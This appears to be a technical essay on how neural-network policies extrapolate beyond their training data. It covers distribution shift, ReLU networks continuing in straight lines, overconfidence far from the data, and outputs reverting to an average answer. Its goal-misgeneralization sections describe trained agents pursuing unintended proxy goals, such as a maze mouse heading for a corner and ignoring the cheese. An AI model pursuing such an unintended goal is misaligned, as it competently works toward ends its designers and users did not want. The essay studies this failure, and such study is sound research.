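# How learned policies extrapolate far from training data, and what that predicts about misgeneralization

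## Policies, planners and the limits of training data

A policy is the part of an artificial agent that chooses actions based on what the agent observes. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup as a loop. The agent keeps an internal state z, the policy π picks an action a = π(z), the environment returns a new observation, and the agent updates its state before acting again. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward on average. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them to make actions that earned more reward more likely.

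In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to steer a cartoon mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) analyses one of these networks and describes their design and training. Each network takes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels as input and outputs one of five actions (a step in one of four directions, or staying put). It has 3.5 million weights and was trained on 100,000 mazes over 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached the cheese. In one version, the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner.

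The policy takes any picture as input and outputs a move, even if the picture is unlike anything in those 100,000 mazes.

### Training support and distribution shift

The training mazes are samples from a probability distribution, and the support of that distribution is roughly the set of inputs that could have appeared in training. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it exactly. A point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has a probability above zero. A point outside the support therefore lies in some open region that is never sampled in training.

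Training data determine the right answer only within their own support. Chen and Xia prove that if some inputs met in use fall outside that support, the training distribution leaves the expected answer there arbitrary. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives an example with training data from a sine wave and from the ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two curves never differ by more than about 0.007, but at 2π the sine is zero and the polynomial is nearly 12. A modeller cannot tell from slightly noisy samples in the inner range which curve produced them, and holding out some of those samples as a check does not help, because both curves fit them. Which curve the model follows outside that range depends on the modeller's choice of features and model, which for a policy means the network's architecture and the way it learns.

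Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of inputs in training and the one in use. The commonest form is covariate shift, where the inputs change and the correct response to each input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) offers a plain case: a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In concept shift, as Chen and Xia use the phrase, the correct response to the same input changes. (Usage is not settled. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies "concept shift" to the arrival of new classes of object.)

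An input is out of distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training data, but it may still lie within the training distribution's support, the set of inputs that could have appeared in training. Suppose no input is more than κ times as likely in use as it was in training. Then the average error in use is at most κ times the average error on the training distribution, because each input's contribution grows by at most that factor. For example, if night scenes made up a tenth of a camera system's training data and it now works only at night, κ = 10 and its average error can be at most ten times as high. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) distinguishes this benign case from the one where test inputs fall outside the support. A trained network extrapolates on those inputs, and the bound no longer applies because no finite κ exists.

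### Three kinds of new input

Inputs can be new in different ways, and there is no reason to expect a network to treat them alike.

The simplest way for an input to fall outside the training data is for a familiar quantity to take a larger value than it did in training. Netanyahu and colleagues give two examples, a robot that must grasp an object bigger than any in its training set and one that must reach for a goal farther away than any it has practised.

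Inputs can also be of an unfamiliar kind, such as a class of object, a colour or a texture with no counterpart in the data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then received 5 to 9, which can't be reached by increasing a single quantity, as a temperature or a speed can.

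A new combination of familiar features is a different kind of novelty. Two parts of the input each lie within the range that training covered, but the pair does not. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives a clear example with a newer set of maze agents, which take in pixels and choose among four moves. Some agents learned to seek an object of one colour and shape, then in a second stage an object of a different colour and shape. An agent trained on black rings and then red crosses has pursued rings and red objects, but never a red ring. The same tests also included green objects, a colour that no agent had met as a goal, so a single test maze could contain both a new combination and a new colour.

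The mouse and cheese example is a case of familiar elements in a new combination. The mouse encountered both cheese and the middle of the maze during training, but never cheese in the middle of the maze.

Whether an input counts as a larger value or a new combination of familiar values depends on how it is written. Netanyahu and colleagues write each new input as a training example plus a difference. If the training numbers run from 1 to 10, then 13 is outside that range, but it is also 9 + 4, and both the number 9 and a gap of 4 occur in training. Rewriting the input does not by itself make the problem easy, because their error bound holds only if the true function factors into a part that depends on the difference and a part that depends on the example, and if the training data cover both well.

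### Far away in which space?

Everyday language suggests that a new point is outside the training data if it falls outside a skin stretched around all the training points. The region inside the skin is called the convex hull, and it contains every weighted average of the training points. On this definition, a prediction inside the hull is interpolation and one outside it is extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that testing whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the training data is close to useless for images. A point inside the hull can't be more extreme than all the training points in any direction. Images have thousands of pixels, so there are a huge number of directions, and a new image is nearly always more extreme in at least one of them. Bárány and Füredi proved how many samples are needed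 when points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull goes to one if the number of samples exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if it falls short. At d = 100, that threshold is about eleven trillion samples.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, since these are not spread evenly through a ball. They used three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (large ones). They cropped or shrank the images to reduce the number of dimensions, then counted the test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they added dimensions and became negligible long before the images reached full size. It also fell quickly when they used a network's internal representation instead of pixels. With ten randomly chosen dimensions from a network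 trained on ImageNet, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull, but only 26% were with twenty dimensions and 1% with thirty.

Yet networks classify images outside the hull very well. If almost every success counts as extrapolation, then being outside the hull cannot explain why a network fails, as Balestriero and colleagues also conclude.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. The last hidden layer of a network may have 128 units, but their activities do not vary independently. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed that layer with a second network and found that eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classification accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. The two findings are compatible. Similarly, a point on a curved wire can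 lie between other points along the wire but outside their convex hull in the surrounding space. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also concludes that both accounts are probably right.

In Bonnasse-Gahot's study, hull membership was an unreliable guide to whether a network classified an image correctly, and distance to the nearest training example was a much better one. With the data compressed to sixteen dimensions, about half the test images fell inside the hull, which allowed a comparison between images inside and outside it. Images far from any training example tended to be misclassified even inside the hull, and images close to one tended to be classified correctly even outside it. This is good evidence for a modest claim, since the networks were small, the data were MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one weak family of models did not fit the pattern on some measures of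 distance.

The digit experiment points to the same conclusion. It measured how similar two images were by how much the same small change in the network's weights would move its output on each. After training, the digits 0 to 4 formed clear clusters by this measure, but the unseen digits remained mixed together. Even 7, which looks much like 1, formed no cluster of its own. Accuracy was higher when the test data were more similar to the training data.

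Distance from the training data therefore has to mean distance in the features a network has learned or been given. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* demonstrates this with a value of x far outside the training range. That value is far away as a raw number, but when x is represented as (sin x, cos x), every value lies on the same circle.

A network learns its features from the training data, so a change that looks drastic to a person may barely change their values. For example, if the cheese never moved in training, a feature that tracks its position would have been of little use.

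### Two ways to solve one maze

A mouse starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid maze, and the cheese is at the top right. One passage runs along the bottom and up the right side to the cheese. Another goes up the left side and stops at a wall.

A planner solves this by search. It needs a world model, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines as an internal model that predicts how an environment evolves and how that depends on the agent's actions. It is a learned distribution p(s′, o′, r | s, a) over the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the current state s and an action a. For the small maze, the model only has to predict which square each move leads to and where the reward is. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four moves. The planner runs each through the model, finds that only right, right,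 up, up reaches the cheese, takes the first step, and searches again from the new square. Murphy calls this decision-time planning. It is slow because each extra move multiplies the number of sequences by four. Twenty moves give about a trillion sequences, so practical planners sample or prune them.

An amortised policy chooses a move in a maze without simulating squares or comparing routes. The network processes the image of the maze once and outputs "right". The optimisation happened earlier, during training on many other mazes. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) explains that such methods are called amortised because they spread the computation used for optimisation over all the problems the network will later meet. A planner searches afresh in each situation x for the action y that minimises an objective f(y; x). A fully amortised model learns a direct map from x to y and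 does not evaluate f after training. This can make it much faster. In one image-modelling task that Amos describes, the amortised network took 0.4 milliseconds to match solutions that took 8 seconds to compute from scratch.

If the cheese is moved to the end of the left-hand passage, a planner whose model registers the move will find the action sequence "up, up". The amortised policy will output whatever its learned mapping gives for the new image. But a planner with a learned world model also depends on what its training data covers, and Murphy warns that the model's predictions can be unreliable in states for which it has no data.

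Many real systems combine learned policies with planning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searches a tree of moves, using a trained network to prioritize branches and evaluate the resulting positions. Its successor, MuZero, also learns the world model. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts is also somewhere between a pure policy and a pure planner. In the essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge regards such reasoning as a very basic form of planning.

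### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

In the full-sized mazes, the mouse always found its cheese in the top right-hand corner. If the cheese were somewhere else, the mouse might blunder about, push against a wall or stop. That would be a capability failure, meaning that its behaviour out of distribution is no longer competent at any goal.

Langosco and colleagues instead saw the mouse run through the unfamiliar maze to the top right-hand corner and ignore the cheese. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy behaves competently out of distribution but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. They also found it in CoinRun, a platform game. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal. It earned exactly the same reward in training as reaching the cheese, and only the new mazes distinguish the two. The sine and the polynomial likewise agree wherever there are data.

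A lost mouse and a corner-seeking mouse both miss the cheese, so telling the two failures apart requires looking at the path as well as the score. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's movements, one in which it is pursuing some reward and one in which it is executing a fixed, unoptimised routine. If the score is low and the movements are more probable under the first explanation, the case counts as goal misgeneralization.

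*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task after a little further tuning. Under this definition, a mouse that could reach the corner but would need almost complete retraining to reach other squares has a capability failure. Neither definition requires the network to have a goal in any deeper sense than behaving as though it had one.

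The distinction matters partly because competent failures can do more harm. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck, which would usually do little or no harm. When they swapped in a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated penalties. The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner whose learned idea of reward is biased. Improving its model of the world would reduce its blunders but could make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

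Orderly behaviour outside the training data occurs in more than a few staged examples. The training of Brown and Young's agents did not determine which of two objects they should prefer, yet a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

This raises two questions. The first is whether we can use knowledge of how networks extrapolate to inputs far from their training data to predict when a system will keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. The second is whether amortised policies fail more gracefully than planners, as Millidge's essay suggests. A failure is graceful to the extent that performance declines slowly, the harm stays small, and people can foresee the failure or detect it in time.

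## Straight-line continuation in networks without normalization

Theorists understand extrapolation best in simple networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU turns a number t into max(0, t), so negative numbers become zero and positive numbers stay the same. The network alternates between computing weighted sums of its inputs, each with an added constant (the bias), and applying the ReLU to every sum. Many modern networks also have normalization layers, which rescale the numbers between these steps. Without them, the output can keep growing as the input moves away from the data.

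### Why the outermost pieces never end

The network f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1) has one input and two hidden units. Below 0, both units are off and the output is zero. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, and the output rises with slope 2. Above 1, both are on and the output falls with slope −1. Neither unit switches again as x increases, so the output keeps falling at that slope, reaching −997 at x = 1,000.

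The same thing happens with many inputs and many layers, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, each ReLU multiplies its input by either one or zero, so the whole network reduces to f(x) = Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and a finite network has finitely many such regions. A ray from the origin can't re-enter a convex region it has left, so it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the network's output along the ray is a straight line.

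*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines ReLU policies for four continuous control tasks and treats each as a piecewise linear map from states to actions. Engineers build similar controllers by hand, with a different linear rule for each range of operating conditions. The policy switches linear rules as the agent's state crosses from one region of state space to another. If the state keeps moving in a fixed direction, it eventually stays in one region, where a single linear rule applies.

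### The theorem on two-layer networks

Counting regions proves that the straight line eventually begins, but not how far from the data it begins or what its slope is. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a more specific result for a ReLU network with two layers of weights (one hidden layer) that is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and learns by gradient descent in infinitesimal steps to minimise squared error.

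For any direction v, the point x₀ = tv lies at distance t from the origin, and x₀ + hv lies a further distance h in the same direction. As t grows, the slope between them, [f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀)]/h, approaches a constant β_v that depends on the training data and on v. The gap between the slope and β_v shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t.

Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary finite networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. They trained these networks on simple curved functions, such as quadratics and cosines, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network, they chose 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 predictions along each one from the edge of the training region outward, and fitted a straight line to them. In over 96% of cases, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. A small bend just past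 the edge would barely lower that figure, but the networks had clearly stopped following the curves they were trained on.

Continuing in a straight line is correct if the true function is linear, but the network learns the right slope only if the data are varied enough. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the network converges to a linear target everywhere if the training support contains a connected set that reaches out from the origin in every direction. A cube around the origin is enough. In principle, 2d examples in d dimensions are also enough if they consist of d perpendicular vectors and their opposites. When they instead held one input at 0.1 throughout training, or allowed some inputs only positive values, the errors outside the data became much larger. They compare this to a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so that some combinations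 of features are missing. Training data in which the cheese is always in the top right-hand corner have similar missing combinations.

### The neural tangent kernel

An infinitely wide network has infinitely many units, so there need not be a last one to switch, and the argument from counting regions fails. The proof relies instead on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are from the point of view of training. For inputs x and x′ it is

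Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩,

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output on x changes when each weight changes slightly, and the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the kernel is large, a training step that raises the output on x also raises it on x′. The experiment on unseen handwritten digits, described earlier, compared images in this way.

In a finite network the kernel changes as the weights change. In the infinitely wide limit it stays fixed throughout training, and the trained network has a simple form: its average output over random starting weights is a weighted sum of the similarities between the new input and each training example,

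f(x) = α₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + αₙΘ(x, xₙ),

with the coefficients α set so that f fits all n examples. Far from the data, then, f can only do what the kernel does.

Xu and colleagues rewrite this sum as f(x) = φ(x)·β, where φ(x) is an infinite list of features and β is the shortest vector of coefficients that fits the data. For a two-layer ReLU network, each random direction w contributes two kinds of feature, x and w·x. Both keep these values when w·x is at least zero and are set to zero otherwise.

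The proof then tracks which switches are on. To include the bias, it appends a 1 to the input, so tv becomes (tv, 1). Whether a switch is on depends only on the direction of this longer vector. As t grows, the 1 matters less, and the direction approaches that of (v, 0). The angle between the two is about 1/t, and the share of switches that have yet to settle is proportional to that angle. Once the switches have settled, every feature is linear in t, and so is any fixed weighted sum of features.

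The effect of late switches on the slope vanishes as t grows, even though the features themselves grow with t. The share of features that switch between t and t + h is of order h/(t(t + h)). Multiplying this by the size of the features, about t + h, and dividing by the step h gives a contribution to the slope of order 1/t.

This argument depends on distance from the origin, which can differ from distance from the data. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) considers the reverse arrangement, with all the training data very far away in one direction and the test point near the origin. The same infinitely wide network then extrapolates as a quadratic, so distance from the data alone does not guarantee a straight line. The origin matters because the kernel stays the same when all the data are rotated about it but changes when they are shifted.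 Near the origin, the appended 1 is no longer negligible and a short move can flip many switches, so the function can bend. The proof needs a small stabilising term because training points so far away are nearly indistinguishable under the kernel. Practitioners usually centre their inputs, which puts the origin in the middle of the data, so Kim's case should be rare.

### Fitting a parabola

Suppose a ReLU network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the parabola has height 1 and slope 2. If the network continues with that slope beyond x = 1, its output is 2x − 1. At x = 2 it predicts 3, and the true value is 4. At x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it predicts 199 instead of 10,000.

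In *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, Hanin (2021) proved an exact version of this for networks with one input and one hidden layer. Of the many such networks that pass through all the training points, those with the smallest weights continue beyond the data along the line through the last two points. If the examples are 0.1 apart, those points are (0.9, 0.81) and (1, 1), the slope is 1.9, and the prediction at x = 10 is 18.1.

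Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent arrives at the smallest weights. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, analyse gradient descent directly and find that a wide network fits a smooth curve through the points, whose exact shape depends on how the weights were initialised. Their theorem for one-input networks covers only the range of the training data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, tested what happens beyond that range by training small ReLU networks on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. The networks typically continued the trend they had at the boundary.

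The prediction of 19 at x = 10 is badly wrong, but anyone who measures the network's slope at the edge of the training range can estimate it in advance. The error can't be foreseen from the network's accuracy inside that range, which may be nearly perfect.

### Other activation functions

The choice of activation function, the nonlinear step between weighted sums (such as ReLU), largely determines how a network behaves far from the training data. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove that ReLU networks of any fixed depth and width become linear along every ray. They also prove that with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, the units saturate far enough out and the output settles to a constant that depends only on the direction.

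That constant may be unlike any value in the data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with a network of sigmoid units, which are also S-shaped. The largest target value in training was 9, but the output levelled off near 20 at one end and 23 at the other.

GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, is standard in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network fitted to a parabola diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows in one direction and fades to zero in the other. Of the network's 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and determined the right-hand tail, and the other 30 had negative weights and determined the left. The slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 the network's output was about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Across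 several widths and random starts, 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. In the exception, every input weight was positive, and the left side flattened.

A straight line or a constant can't continue a wave. A network of sine units could, but it is hard to train because shifting a unit's input by a full period leaves its output unchanged, which creates endless local minima. Ziyin and colleagues propose the activation function x + sin²(x), which they call Snake. Its wiggle repeats forever, but the function never decreases, which makes training easier. A Snake network trained on part of a sine wave continued it at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height. They also prove that a wide enough Snake network can match any reasonably smooth periodic function along the whole line, but the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

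Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own tests, where networks extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the target. With squaring as the activation, a two-layer network continued a quadratic correctly. A four-layer network did not, since squaring three times in a row produces polynomials of up to the eighth degree. So the designer who picks an activation function is also guessing, usually without meaning to, at the rule that holds outside the data. (Rocha and colleagues build a general criterion for extrapolation on this observation.)

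### Why classifiers grow more certain far away

A classifier outputs a score for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so only the differences between scores matter. In the outermost regions of a ReLU network, each score changes linearly along a ray, so the gap between two scores with different slopes keeps growing. Suppose one of two classes leads by 2 points there, which gives it a probability of 88%. Five times farther out along the ray, the lead is about 10 points and the probability is 99.995%.

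Hein and colleagues prove that this happens along almost every ray. The confidence in one class tends to 100%, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the outer region, and identical slopes are very unlikely in a normally trained network. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not prevent this. If the scores are divided by five, the same confidence appears five times farther out. Letting the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low does not help either, because its confidence is high far from the training data.

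This overconfidence comes from the architecture, since other classifiers behave differently. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, in which each unit responds only to inputs near a stored example, gives every class nearly the same probability far from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) instead modifies the ReLU network, replacing fixed weights in at least the last layer with a bell-shaped distribution over possible weights. The uncertainty in the score then grows in proportion to distance, as the score does, so with two classes the confidence levels off below 100%.

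That limit can still be too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds infinitely many ReLU features, which make the variance grow with the cube of distance instead of the square. The uncertainty then grows faster than the score, and far from the data the model's predictions become as uncertain as possible. A standard ReLU classifier has no such safeguard against high confidence there.

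### Wide, shallow and far from the origin

The theorem of Xu and colleagues applies to an idealised network in the kernel regime, where a network behaves almost as if it were linear in its weights and its features hardly change during training. Jin and Montúfar distinguish this from the adaptive regime, where the near-linear behaviour does not hold. A policy that learns to pick out cheese, walls and corners from raw pixels presumably depends on features that do change, so the proof does not cover it. The geometry of ReLU networks still guarantees that the output eventually follows a straight line, but it does not guarantee the theorem's rate.

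Results for deeper networks are weaker. Ziomek and colleagues consider infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any depth, with ReLUs and similar activations. They prove that for some training sets the average output grows without limit somewhere in the input space, but not that it grows in a straight line. Adding a single normalization layer prevents this growth.

The more serious restriction for the maze agents is that all of these results describe inputs that grow ever larger along a ray, such as a speed, distance or voltage beyond its training range. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Moving the cheese from the corner to the middle of the maze changes a few pixels and leaves the image about as far from the origin as before. Theorems about rays don't predict what the network will do with a new combination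 like this.

### Actions far from the data

When inputs can grow, the consequences depend on how the policy turns its outputs into actions. If the output is the action, such as a steering angle or a motor voltage, the action can grow with the input. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose network sets voltages from camera images. If the camera picks up light brighter than anything in training, the voltages may become extreme. Real systems often clip commands, which limits the size of the action but not its direction, so the arm may still push in the wrong direction as hard as the limit allows.

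A straight-line continuation can also be correct for the task. For example, a controller that pushes a pendulum back towards upright in proportion to its tilt follows a linear rule. A policy that has learned this rule near the edge of its training data will still act correctly somewhat beyond that edge, as long as the physics stays roughly linear.

A policy that chooses among a few discrete actions can't output anything extreme, because every output is a legal move. But if it picks moves with a softmax over scores from a ReLU network, the argument of Hein and colleagues still applies. Far along almost any ray, the probability of one move approaches 100%, and that move is the one whose score has the steepest upward slope in that direction. An agent that sometimes tried other moves in training stops doing so. While its inputs stay in that outer region, it repeats the same move, even if this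 means walking into a wall. This would be a capability failure, and a monitor that watches for low confidence would miss it.

Some policies have no separate output for the action. They learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and choose the action with the highest estimate. Because the action is an input to the network, the network can extrapolate over actions even when the state is familiar. Suppose a car's training data contain only steering between −0.3 and 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the estimated reward is still rising at 0.3. If the estimate continues in a straight line, it is highest at 1, full lock, which the car has never tried. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, the network's estimates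 should level off or fall outside those data, and must stay below the best value inside them, because the data don't show the true trend beyond their range. Otherwise the agent will choose an action because the network has overestimated it.

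## Bounded outputs and the return to an average answer

In most tests on photographs and text, a network's predictions become more alike and drift towards one particular answer as inputs become less familiar. If a ReLU network's output keeps growing along a straight line, we would expect more extreme answers instead.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, identify that answer as the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises average training loss when the input is ignored. For N training labels yᵢ and a loss function ℒ, it is the value f* that minimises

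(1/N) · [ℒ(f, y₁) + … + ℒ(f, y_N)].

Their hypothesis is that the less likely an input is under the training distribution, the closer the network's output tends to come to f*.

The loss function determines what f* is. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct class, and f* is then the frequency of each class in the training data. With squared error, f* is the average label. Some networks output a mean and a standard deviation and are trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which penalises labels that are improbable under the bell curve they define. In that case, f* is the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels. Far from its training data, a network of this kind that estimates ages from faces would output the average training age and a large standard deviation.

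### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues trained image networks and one small language network on eight datasets, then tested each on data that differed from its training set in a known way.

| Training data | Test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same classes with synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs (200 classes) | Artistic renditions and sketches of the same classes |
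| OfficeHome product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS, 17 classes of living things | New subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS, 26 classes of non-living things | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Skin-lesion images | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace portraits | Blurred portraits |

The networks for skin lesions and faces predicted a number and were trained with the Gaussian loss. For the other datasets, the team trained ordinary classifiers with cross-entropy. They also trained networks with squared error to predict the reward for choosing each class or for declining to answer.

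To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell test data from training data. The "OOD score" is the classifier's average confidence that the test examples came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means it can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always can. They measured how far the reward predictors' outputs were from f* using mean squared difference. For the other models, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Predictions tended to be closer to f* when the OOD score was higher, across losses, architectures and kinds of shift, though many stopped well short of it.

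The networks with the Gaussian loss predicted a larger standard deviation as the shift grew, so unfamiliar inputs don't just make all the output numbers smaller. In a softmax classifier with equally common classes, smaller outputs alone could look like a return to f*, because softmax turns scores near zero into nearly equal probabilities.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in both measurements. A test set containing only one easy kind of training image would get a high OOD score, although the network would handle it well. Distances to f* are comparable between datasets only if the datasets have roughly the same mix of labels. The Amazon result should also be given less weight because, to strengthen the shift, the team kept only the reviews that the network misclassified, and a network is probably less confident about those anyway.

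The trend also has two exceptions. The first is adversarial images, which an attacker makes by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. On handwritten digits altered in this way, predictions moved away from f*, even though the altered images were easy to distinguish from the training set. The second involves the face network, which reverted towards f* when portraits were blurred but not when they contained impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the picture. With more noise, it predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise strongly activated a feature learned in training, even though no training image contained that kind of corruption.

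### Why the signal fades

A layer's weighted sums are Wφ + b, where φ is the incoming activations, W is the weight matrix and b is the biases. Only Wφ depends on the input. If it becomes small, the biases determine the output.

Kang and colleagues looked for this in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they tested on rotated digits and noisy photographs. They divided the average squared length of Wφ on the shifted inputs by its average on training inputs. In the later layers, this ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell further with each layer. For example, if an unfamiliar input lost half its relative strength at every layer, about 3% would remain after five layers.

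A trained weight matrix W responds strongly to a few directions in activation space and weakly to the rest. Training inputs produce activations that lie mostly along the strong directions. For shifted inputs, a smaller share of each activation lay along those directions, so multiplying by W removed more of the activation.

This explains why the output becomes constant, but not why the constant should be a good average. To check whether it was, the team set the signal at a late layer to zero and computed the output from the remaining biases. This output closely matched f* for both classifiers and reward predictors. The signal also faded in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

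They support the mechanism with theory for deep ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes, trained by gradient descent in infinitesimal steps. Such training favours small weights, and in deep, wide networks this pushes each weight matrix towards passing on a single direction. Activations outside that direction nearly vanish by the last layer. If the last layer has a bias, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points nearest the decision boundary. It therefore approximates f* only if those points have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. The theory does not prove the step that matters most here, that unfamiliar inputs miss the favoured direction. Kang and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, reasoning that training never optimised the network for such inputs. The hypothesis fails for adversarial images, whose activations were larger than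 normal in every layer, perhaps because the attack aligns them with the weights.

### When the average answer is safe

A designer who knows f* in advance can try to make it a cautious action. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. An agent earns +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming a class that is right with probability p earns 5p − 4 on average, so the agent should answer only if p is above 0.8.

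The agent's network predicts the reward of each option, and the agent picks the highest. Any given class is right for one image in ten, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

while the average for abstaining is 0. A network that has reverted all the way to these averages therefore abstains. Partial reversion can be enough. Suppose the estimate for the correct class starts at +1 and moves in a straight line towards −3.5. It drops below zero after only 22% of the journey.

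In tests on four datasets, this agent abstained more often as the shift grew. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor did increasingly better on unfamiliar ones. It also came fairly close to an "oracle", a classifier with a confidence threshold that the team calibrated on the shifted test data itself. The oracle shows that a classifier can abstain well too if someone adds a suitable threshold, so the experiment is better evidence for putting the cost of errors into training than for reward prediction as such. (Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available.)

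The average can just as easily be dangerous. Suppose a driving policy learns from recordings in which drivers meet an obstacle and half of them swerve left (−1) and half right (+1). If it always steers by the same amount c, its average squared error is

½(c + 1)² + ½(c − 1)² = c² + 1,

which is smallest at c = 0. The policy's average answer is to drive straight into the obstacle, which no driver in the recordings did. If the policy instead chose between "left" and "right" and learned with cross-entropy, f* would be a 50% chance of each, and every choice would avoid the obstacle.

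Averages over a whole dataset raise the same problem. A speed controller trained on motorway recordings has an average answer close to motorway speed, but the sensible response to a strange scene is to slow down. Reverting to the average is therefore safe only if training has produced a safe average answer. Reversion does at least make behaviour easier to predict, because anyone with the training labels and the loss function can compute f* before the system meets an unfamiliar input.

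All of these tests involve a single decision per input. Kang and colleagues leave open how reversion affects behavior over many steps, where one cautious action changes what the agent sees next.

### One normalization layer bounds the output

Outputs tend to revert to an average answer, but there are exceptions. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single layer normalization anywhere in a very wide network keeps its average output within a fixed bound. This bound holds for every input, though it locates the output less precisely than reversion does.

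Layer normalization replaces each activation zⱼ in a layer with (zⱼ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's activations. Far from the origin, doubling the input roughly doubles every activation, and therefore μ and σ too, so the normalized values hardly change.

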